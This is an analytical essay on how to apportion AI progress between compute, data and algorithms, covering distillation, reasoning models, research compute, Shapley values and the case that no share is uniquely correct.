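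The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which do little to measure the benefit of the Pile's variety. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that better data improves benchmark scores more than perplexity, so data's share may depend on which of the two is used to measure progress.

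Anson Ho attributes most software progress to data, but his Epoch AI essay gives a further reason for doubt. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data (text generated by AI) and still found very fast progress.

The table shows how much the shares depend on where data is counted. It assumes that compute grows fivefold a year, that software improves tenfold, as Ho guessed, and that data supplies 66% of the software gain on a logarithmic scale. The 66% figure comes from small pre-training runs, so the shares are only illustrative.

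| Where better data counts | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With algorithms | 41% | included in algorithms | 59% |
| As a third factor | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| With compute | 80% | included in compute | 20% |

The 80% is the combined share of compute and data. It would be useful for estimating how much progress a developer can buy, since developers pay for both. Millidge thinks spending on data may be growing about as fast as spending on compute, though from a much lower level.

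### Compute spent on another model

DistilBERT, the distilled model mentioned earlier, took only about 3% of BERT's training compute, an apparent 33-fold reduction. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Training both models took about 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

Counting the original model's training as part of a distilled model's compute can reverse the split between compute and algorithms. Suppose DistilBERT performed exactly as well as BERT, and compare it with an ordinary model trained on the same small compute budget. If only DistilBERT's own training counts, compute didn't grow and algorithms get all the credit. If BERT's training counts too, compute grew 34-fold, slightly more than an ordinary model would need for the same improvement, so compute's logarithmic share is 101%.

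Counting all of a teacher's compute against one student understates the student's efficiency if the teacher has other uses. If the teacher's compute is divided among ten students, each student accounts for 0.13 units and the gain is about 8-fold. With a hundred students, the gain is 25-fold. The measured efficiency of a distilled model therefore depends partly on how many other models its developer distils from the same teacher.

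The problem also affects comparisons between leading models. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from chip hours that DeepSeek-V3 was about 11 times as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and warn that their method can't account for differences in training data. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of its reasoning model, R1. Some of the 11-fold gain may therefore have come from compute spent on another model. Synthetic data raises the same problem, because training and running the model that generated it also took compute.

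### Compute spent on the answer

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. In the same Epoch AI article, Ho and Berg estimated the benefit of this by comparing o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of around 10.

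Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute, so almost the whole gain counts as algorithmic. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and "extended thinking" multiplies that number by another 10 to 20. Generating these extra tokens takes compute that training figures don't include.

Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the tenfold gain to reasoning training and half to extended thinking, which is about 3.2-fold each on a logarithmic scale. In a year when training compute grew fivefold and reasoning was the only other improvement, compute's share of the year's progress would be 41%. Counting the gain from extended thinking as compute would raise that share to 71%.

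The even split depends on the order in which the changes are made, as in any sequential counterfactual. Ho and Berg first compared the older Claude with the newer one, then turned on extended thinking in the newer one. They had no result for the older model with extended thinking, and it might have gained little without reasoning training. They also had to assume that the newer Claude differed from the older one only in having that training.

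### Research runs on compute

Researchers test ideas by training models, so compute also helps to produce algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

Tests of old and new programs on old and new machines don't measure compute's role in developing the new programs. Fichte and colleagues showed how well SAT solvers from 2019 run on a 1999 computer, but not whether programmers with only 1999 computers would have written those solvers.

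*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. Nine took almost no training compute. Among the rest, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fiftieth of GPT-2's estimated training compute, and ran on one machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible even under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

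That conclusion needs more support. As Barnett acknowledges, the papers leave out failed experiments, many later tests at larger scale, and the compute used in the earlier research they built on. The count also gives all innovations equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes account for most of the gain. The original transformer experiments would have fitted under the cap, but the Chinchilla correction probably would not, since finding it took many compute-intensive runs.

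Researchers don't always need all the compute they use. With less, they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. In the discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a reader argued that researchers could plausibly have found even the refined techniques in current models through small experiments and careful extrapolation.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace research compute. Its baseline model suggests that labour can replace compute easily, so more researchers could keep improving algorithms without more compute. A second model, which allows for experiments that must grow with frontier models, suggests that labour can hardly replace compute. In that case, algorithmic progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing, however many researchers there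 were.

Labour and compute are also becoming harder to separate, because AI systems now do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of the company's research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour, but leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to future work.

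### Algorithms made for big computers

Growing compute may also have influenced which algorithms researchers looked for. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important algorithms help more in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed such algorithms because they expected larger runs. If compute had stayed scarce, researchers would have had little reason to look for methods that help only in large runs, and no way to test them. They might have found better methods for small runs instead, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

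Forethought's notes add that large runs make it easier to notice algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. If a good transformer is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM at some scale, a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient. In a small run, where the transformer's advantage is much smaller, the same mistakes could hide it.

The combination of new algorithms and old compute can mean two things. It can mean using the old compute to run the algorithms that researchers developed with access to new compute, which gives an error of 50 in the invented example. It can also mean using the algorithms that researchers would have developed if they had kept the old compute. Suppose those would have been different and reached an error of 42.

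| Algorithms paired with old compute | Error | Gain from algorithms alone | Interaction | Compute's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ones researchers actually found | 50 | 10 | 10 | 62.5% |
| The ones they would have found without new compute | 42 | 18 | 2 | 52.5% |

The first row shows how today's algorithms would perform on old computers, which researchers can test. The second shows how far the field would have got without more compute, so it is more useful for judging a compute cap. But the 42 refers to research that never happened, and Cunningham and colleagues offer their explanation only as a possibility.

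### Algorithms that bring in compute

Better algorithms can also increase the amount of compute that developers use. Patel and Han think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Methods that fix these problems may not help a small model. This makes it especially hard to estimate what old algorithms would achieve with new compute, because a 2019 method might fail when run with a 2025 compute budget.

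Better models also attract money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within AI companies. Its strength is hard to measure. They report that company revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors supply most of what AI companies spend, so the growth of compute also depends on what those investors expect from future models.

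### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of compute is the improvement it brings with algorithms held fixed. Its total effect also includes the algorithms that researchers found because they had more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of the difference. They measure capability by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, and assume that it depends on effective compute, A × C. For algorithmic efficiency they use a standard equation from the economics of research:

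dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and E is the compute spent on experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

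growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

with growth measured in logarithms. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the total effect on effective compute is 1 + λ/β times the direct effect. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the total effect would be nearly twice as large as the direct one.

This version assumes that compute is the only input to research, so it credits compute with all progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input, with a weight of 67% to compute's 33%. The table combines these weights with fivefold annual growth in compute. The first column uses Whitfill and colleagues' figure for staff growth at OpenAI, and the second uses the top of the range that Cunningham and colleagues report for leading AI companies.

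| Source of growth in effective compute | Staff grow 1.6-fold a year | Staff grow 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs (direct effect) | 67% | 57% |
| Algorithms due to more research compute | 21% | 18% |
| Algorithms due to more researchers | 12% | 25% |
| Total effect of compute | 88% | 75% |

These shares follow from an assumed equation and rough estimates. Whitfill and colleagues found that capability rose with training compute at similar rates in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This supports the assumed link between compute and capability, but doesn't test whether research compute produces algorithms. The first column implies that algorithms improve 2.2-fold a year, and the second implies 3.3-fold. The second figure is closer to the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues estimated separately, but the 95% interval for their estimate runs from about 2 to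 37.

Whether compute and algorithms are separate factors affects forecasts. With the values in the first column, halving the growth of compute would slow progress by 33% if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. If algorithms also improved more slowly because researchers had less compute, the slowdown would be 44%, close to the 45% that Whitfill and colleagues calculate. It could be larger if companies also hired fewer researchers, since the same investment pays for compute and staff.

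### Shapley values with a causal order

The ordinary Shapley value averages over both orders in which compute and algorithms can change, even if one factor caused the other. *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) drops the symmetry axiom so that some orders can count more than others. If compute caused algorithmic progress, an analyst can use only the order in which compute changes first.

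With the error rates in the invented example, this gives compute 20 of the 40 points, or 50%, compared with 62.5% under the ordinary Shapley value. Treating compute as the cause reduces its credit because compute is then added first, which excludes its half of the interaction. Its credit also includes nothing for the algorithms it made possible, because the 20 points are calculated with the old algorithms.

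The analyst therefore has to change the value of each combination as well as the order. Frye and colleagues predict the remaining factors from those already changed instead of keeping them at their old levels. Prediction alone can mislead, because compute and algorithms may rise together without one causing the other. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the effect of an intervention, which for compute is what would happen if someone raised it and let algorithms respond.

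Suppose new compute, with no increase in the number of researchers, would have led to algorithms that cut the error from 40 to 28. Raising compute alone then reduces the error by 32 points, 20 directly and 12 through better algorithms. If algorithms don't affect compute, running the new algorithms on the old compute still reduces the error by 10 points. Compute therefore contributes 32 points if it changes first and 30 if it changes last, an average of 31. The table also shows the two extremes, in which algorithms don't respond to compute at all or respond completely.

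| Error after algorithms respond to new compute | Ordinary Shapley share | Causal share, both orders | Causal share, compute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no response) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 28 | 62.5% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 20 (all new algorithms) | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

If better algorithms had instead attracted all of the new compute, using only the order in which algorithms change first would give compute no credit. So the same four error rates are compatible with any compute share from 0% to 100%, depending on the causal relationship between compute and algorithms.

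Both methods need a causal order without loops, but compute and algorithms influence each other over time. An analyst can remove the loop by treating each year's compute and algorithms as separate variables, so that compute in 2022 affects algorithms in 2023, which affect compute in 2024. This requires estimating each of these effects.

Changing one input and measuring how the other responds would give better evidence than knowing which rose first, because developers may buy chips in anticipation of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets. They acknowledge the expense and propose a cheaper survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. A trial could show how a team's results change over a few months, but not which ideas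 the whole field would have pursued over a decade with less compute.

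## Whether jointly produced progress has a correct division

Researchers could still disagree about compute's share of progress even if they had run every combination of old and new compute and algorithms, and knew how each factor had influenced the other. A sceptic would say this is because no correct share exists.

### The sceptical argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. A share is a fact about progress only if it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice.
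2. When compute and algorithms interact, the share depends on the order in which they change and on the outcome scale.
3. Nothing about how developers built the systems, or how well the systems performed, shows which order or scale is right.

It follows that when the factors interact, there is no fact about the share.

Even exact measurements of a rectangle don't show which division of credit for its growth between length and width is correct. Suppose a field grows from 10 by 10 metres to 20 metres long and 30 wide, so its area rises from 100 to 600 square metres. The extra length alone would add 100 square metres, and the extra width alone would add 200. The other 200 are in a corner that exists only because both sides grew. Length gets 20% of the credit if it changes first, 60% if it changes last, 40% under the Shapley value and 39% with logarithmic shares.

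On a logarithmic scale there is no corner to divide, because area is exactly length times width, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But a harvest depends on the area itself, not its logarithm, so a farmer has no obvious reason to prefer that scale.

The argument's requirement that a share be independent of every choice is too strict. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both are facts. A compute share could likewise be a fact relative to a stated order and scale, but people often quote compute shares without stating either.

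The Divisia index follows the path that compute and algorithms actually took from the old system to the new one. Using this history settles which path to choose, but not whether to measure progress in error, loss or something else.

### Bricklayers, genes and forces

Biologists have had the same dispute about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) took the sceptical side. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each person's bricks. But if one person prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks wouldn't show who contributed more. Lewontin concluded that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much of an individual result each one produced, for example how many inches of a person's height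 came from genes.

Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by dividing variation instead. They used analysis of variance, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and only for the population studied. Environment may account for little of the variation because height barely responds to it, in which case improving the environment is pointless. It may also account for little because people happen to live in similar conditions, and then a new environment could change height a great deal.

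Compute shares have the same weakness. In a year when training compute hardly grows, compute's share of progress is close to zero, even if ten times the compute would have brought a large improvement.

Lewontin preferred to study the norm of reaction, which shows what each genotype produces in each environment. One graph in the article shows how well fruit fly larvae of different genotypes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so the genotype that survives best at one temperature may not be the best at another. The four corners are a small norm of reaction for AI systems, and the loss curves of LSTMs and transformers are a larger one.

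Lewontin made an exception for cases where the differences between genotypes are the same in every environment. The effects then add, and analysis of variance does reveal what each factor does. But a study of a narrow range can easily miss an interaction that appears over a wider one. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of compute over two and a half years, but that period may be too short to reveal an interaction.

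In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober examined when it makes sense to speak of each cause's separate contribution. When gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, each produces the acceleration it would produce alone, and the total is their sum. A plant's genes and environment are different, because neither can produce a plant without the other.

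By this test, we can't say how much of GPT-4's performance came from compute, since an algorithm with no compute has no performance. An improvement over an earlier model is easier to divide, because we can measure the gain from changing only the compute or only the algorithms. But those two gains add up to the whole improvement only if new compute adds the same amount of performance with the old algorithms as with the new ones.

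### What four ranked outcomes can settle

Whether the interaction is zero depends on the scale used to measure performance. An order-preserving rescaling, such as replacing loss with its logarithm, can make a zero interaction nonzero, or the reverse, without changing how systems rank.

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving rescaling makes it disappear. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate why the choice of scale matters with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. They credit a 1978 article by the psychologist Geoff Loftus with explaining removable interactions to their field, and found that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of them 33 years later.

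The same idea proves that compute's share of progress depends on how performance is scaled. Suppose that new compute and new algorithms each improve performance alone, that both together improve it more than either alone, and that one does more alone than the other. Then some order-preserving rescaling of performance removes the interaction across the four combinations of old and new compute and algorithms. Different rescalings of this kind can give the weaker factor any share between zero and one half.

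To prove it, rank the four systems from worst to best and give them these scores, where x is any number between 0 and 1/2:

- old system: 0
- weaker change alone: x
- stronger change alone: 1 − x
- both changes: 1

The scores keep the original order because x is smaller than 1 − x. Any rising curve through the four points extends the new scale to other levels of performance. The interaction is

1 − x − (1 − x) + 0 = 0

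so the weaker factor adds x whether it changes first or last. Its share is x in both orders, and therefore also under the Shapley value. Since x can be any number between 0 and 1/2, so can the share. If the two changes are equally good alone, they must have the same score, and each gets exactly half.

If the test in the invented example has five options per question, guessing gives an error of 80%, and the four systems score 20, 30, 40 and 60 points above guessing. New algorithms multiply this score by 1.5 with either amount of compute, and new compute doubles it with either set of algorithms. Algorithms and compute therefore have no interaction on the logarithm of the score, and compute's share is log 2 / log 3, or 63%. The table compares this scale with two arbitrary ones, all adjusted to run from 0 to 100.

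| System | Error | Logarithm of score above guessing | Arbitrary scale A | Arbitrary scale B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithms, old compute | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New algorithms, old compute | 50 | 37 | 5 | 49 |
| Old algorithms, new compute | 40 | 63 | 95 | 51 |
| New algorithms, new compute | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compute's share | | 63% | 95% | 51% |

All three scales rank the systems the same way, and none has an interaction between compute and algorithms. Their shared ranking shows only that compute did more than algorithms.

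Some of these rescalings would produce very strange units. For the SAT solvers Grasp and MapleSat19, the four corners were 73, 76, 77 and 195 formulas solved. A scale that removes this interaction must give more weight to the four formulas between 73 and 77 than to the 118 between 77 and 195. Anyone who cares about the number of formulas solved would reject it. An interaction can therefore be real despite the proof, but keeping one requires a reason to prefer a particular unit.

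If a change helps in one case and hurts in the other, no rescaling can remove the interaction. The fitted lines for LSTMs and transformers cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, so a comparison that starts below that point and ends above it has this kind of interaction.

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) extends the result to average effects. A two-by-two table has three effects, the average effect of each factor and their interaction, and the paper shows that a change of scale could always account for the smallest. With two factors, a factor's average effect is also its Shapley credit. Suppose new algorithms raise error from 60 to 65 with old compute but lower it from 40 to 20 with new compute. Their Shapley credit is 7.5 points, but stretching the scale between 60 and 65 far enough makes it negative. In such a case, the ranking of the four error rates doesn't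 show whether the new algorithms helped on average.

### Testing with more than two levels

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement, which shows how to use rankings to test whether there is any scale on which the effects of two factors add. The simplest useful test needs three levels of each factor. The table gives invented error rates.

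| Algorithms | Small compute | Medium compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 52 | 40 |
| Middle | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Late | 44 | 28 | 15 |

No order-preserving rescaling can make the effects of algorithms and compute in this table add. Middle algorithms with small compute (50) beat early algorithms with medium compute (52), so if the effects added, moving from early to middle algorithms would be worth more than moving from small to medium compute. Late algorithms with medium compute (28) beat middle algorithms with large compute (30), so moving from middle to late algorithms would also be worth more than moving from medium to large compute. Moving from early to late algorithms would then be worth more than moving from small to large compute. But late algorithms with small compute (44) do worse than early algorithms with large compute (40). This argument uses only the ranking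 of the results, which an order-preserving rescaling doesn't change.

If a table with many closely spaced levels passes every test of this kind, the theory guarantees a scale on which the effects add. That scale is unique except for its zero point and the size of its unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Changing the zero point or unit doesn't affect percentages of a change, so everyone who used an additive scale would get the same compute share. The freedom to choose any share up to one half comes from having only the four corners of the table.

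Two algorithms tested at many levels of compute can't rule out an additive scale if the new one is always better, but they do narrow the share. The lines fitted by Gundlach and colleagues show which LSTM matches which modern transformer:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs to match it (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 6.0 × 10²³ |

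On any additive scale, the increase in compute in each row is worth the same as the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Growth from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP covers the first two increases but only part of the third, so compute growth is worth between two and three switches, and its share is between 67% and 75%. This calculation depends on which models match, not on the unit of loss. In log loss, the share ran from 59% to 82% depending on the order. The narrower range still assumes that an additive scale exists and that the lines can be extended far beyond the experiments.

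A proper test would need at least three algorithms, each trained with at least three compute budgets. Patel and Han's grid is large enough to test whether recipes and data are additive, but each combination was run only once, so noise could easily reverse some of the close rankings.

### Four replies to the sceptic

Defenders of the Shapley value can use its axioms to choose a division that the facts leave open, but only if people have already agreed on a unit and want a fair way to divide it. The axioms determine how to treat the order in which compute and algorithms are added, but not the scale on which progress is measured. In the proof above, changing the scale moved the weaker factor's Shapley share through every value between zero and one half. The symmetry axiom is also a rule about fair treatment, not a description of how compute and algorithms work.

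A better reply is that effective compute is a natural unit, because algorithms and compute both work through it. Garcia-Marques and colleagues show the appeal of this idea with an invented example in which some runners get a free place in a five-kilometre race three months ahead, others get one only a week ahead, and some train with a friend.

| Runner | Training runs per week | Race time in minutes |
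|---|---|---|
| Late place, alone | 2 | 30 |
| Late place, with a friend | 3 | 25 |
| Early place, alone | 4 | 23 |
| Early place, with a friend | 5 | 22 |

The friend alone saves 5 minutes and the early place alone saves 7, but together they save only 8. Their effects do add when measured in training runs, because the friend leads to one extra run and the early place to two, making three together. Someone who knows that both work only by increasing training has a good reason to count training runs and give the early place two-thirds of the credit.

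Effective compute would play the same role if performance depended on algorithms and compute only through their product. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a 7.9-fold gain at a reducible loss of 3.4 and a 29-fold gain at 2.5, so effective compute isn't a fixed unit for the whole period since 2012. Treating it as one is more reasonable for changes such as better optimizers, whose gains stayed about constant across the small models they tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes checking this directly for frontier models by measuring how much capability rises at each of several fixed compute budgets.

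An analyst can also report the interval between the results for the two orders instead of choosing one. In the invented example, that interval is 50% to 75% for compute. Both ends correspond to effects that an experiment could measure, so the interval is more informative than the average alone. But readers may mistake it for a margin of error, when it reflects only the choice of order and not the choice of scale. On the logarithmic scale above, the same four systems give compute exactly 63% in either order. Compute's share along the path that developers actually took can also fall outside the interval if better algorithms make compute more useful in one part of the range and less useful in another.

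The last reply is that a share can be correct relative to a question. On this view, no single compute share is correct for every question, but not every choice of order and scale is arbitrary, because a question's purpose can determine both. This is the most convincing of the four replies, though it also means that many questions don't need a share at all.

### Matching questions to quantities

The table shows what each question requires, using the four error rates in the invented example.

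| Question | What to calculate | Result | Needs a share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factor did more alone? | Compare the two mixed systems | Compute, with an error of 40 against 50 | No |
| What if compute had stopped growing? | Compare the actual system with new algorithms on old compute | 30 points lost | No |
| What if algorithms had been frozen? | Compare the actual system with old algorithms on new compute | 20 points lost | No |
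| What will the next tenfold of compute buy? | Extend the current algorithms' curve | Not in the four corners | No |
| Who deserves the credit? | Divide the total by an agreed rule | 25 points and 15 points under the Shapley value | Yes |

Without compute growth, the loss would be 30 points if researchers had still found the same algorithms. If they had instead developed algorithms under scarcity that reached the error of 42 imagined earlier, the loss would be 22 points. Estimating what would have happened therefore requires evidence about how researchers respond to scarcity, which no method of dividing credit provides. In the extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, where capability equals min(A, T) × T, capability can't exceed T² if compute stops growing, unless researchers turn to algorithms that don't need large runs.

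Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effects of a future slowdown without using a share. The forecast needs only the combined size of compute's direct and indirect effects, which comes from past growth:

future growth in task length = (past growth in task length / past growth in compute) × future growth in compute

They again measure AI agents' capability by task length. In their model, halving compute growth also halves growth in task length. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, they estimated in 2025 that agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. For an 80% success rate, the estimated delay was seven years. The delays could be much shorter if AI researchers could improve algorithms without more experimental compute, which the model rules out.

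The effect of freezing algorithms depends on when they are frozen. According to the lines fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer trained with 10²² FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.78. The loss would be 1.33 if developers had kept the LSTM, and about 0.83 if they had adopted the 2017-style transformer but never improved it. Most of the benefit came from the switch to the transformer, so freezing algorithms just before or just after that switch gives very different results. A single percentage for algorithms over the whole period would hide this difference.

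The gain from the next tenfold increase in compute depends on how steeply loss falls with compute for the algorithms developers use now. On the modern transformer's fitted line, ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible loss, whether compute's share of past progress was 40% or 90%. A developer choosing between more chips and more researchers also needs to compare the expected gain from each with its cost, and shares of past progress include neither.

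Credit is different because the parts must add up to the whole. Suppose a company promises its compute and algorithm teams a joint bonus of $1 million for each point of error they remove. The contract sets the scale by measuring progress in points of error. If neither team has a claim to be counted first, the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, is a reasonable way to divide the bonus. The compute team would get $25 million and the algorithm team $15 million.

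People may think credit should depend on effort, cost or risk, which the error rates don't measure. Courts face a similar problem when several parties cause the same harm. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines what it can mean to call one cause more important than another, and whether that comparison could help divide legal responsibility. The teams would also have to agree on what makes one contribution more important than another, preferably before anyone knows the results.
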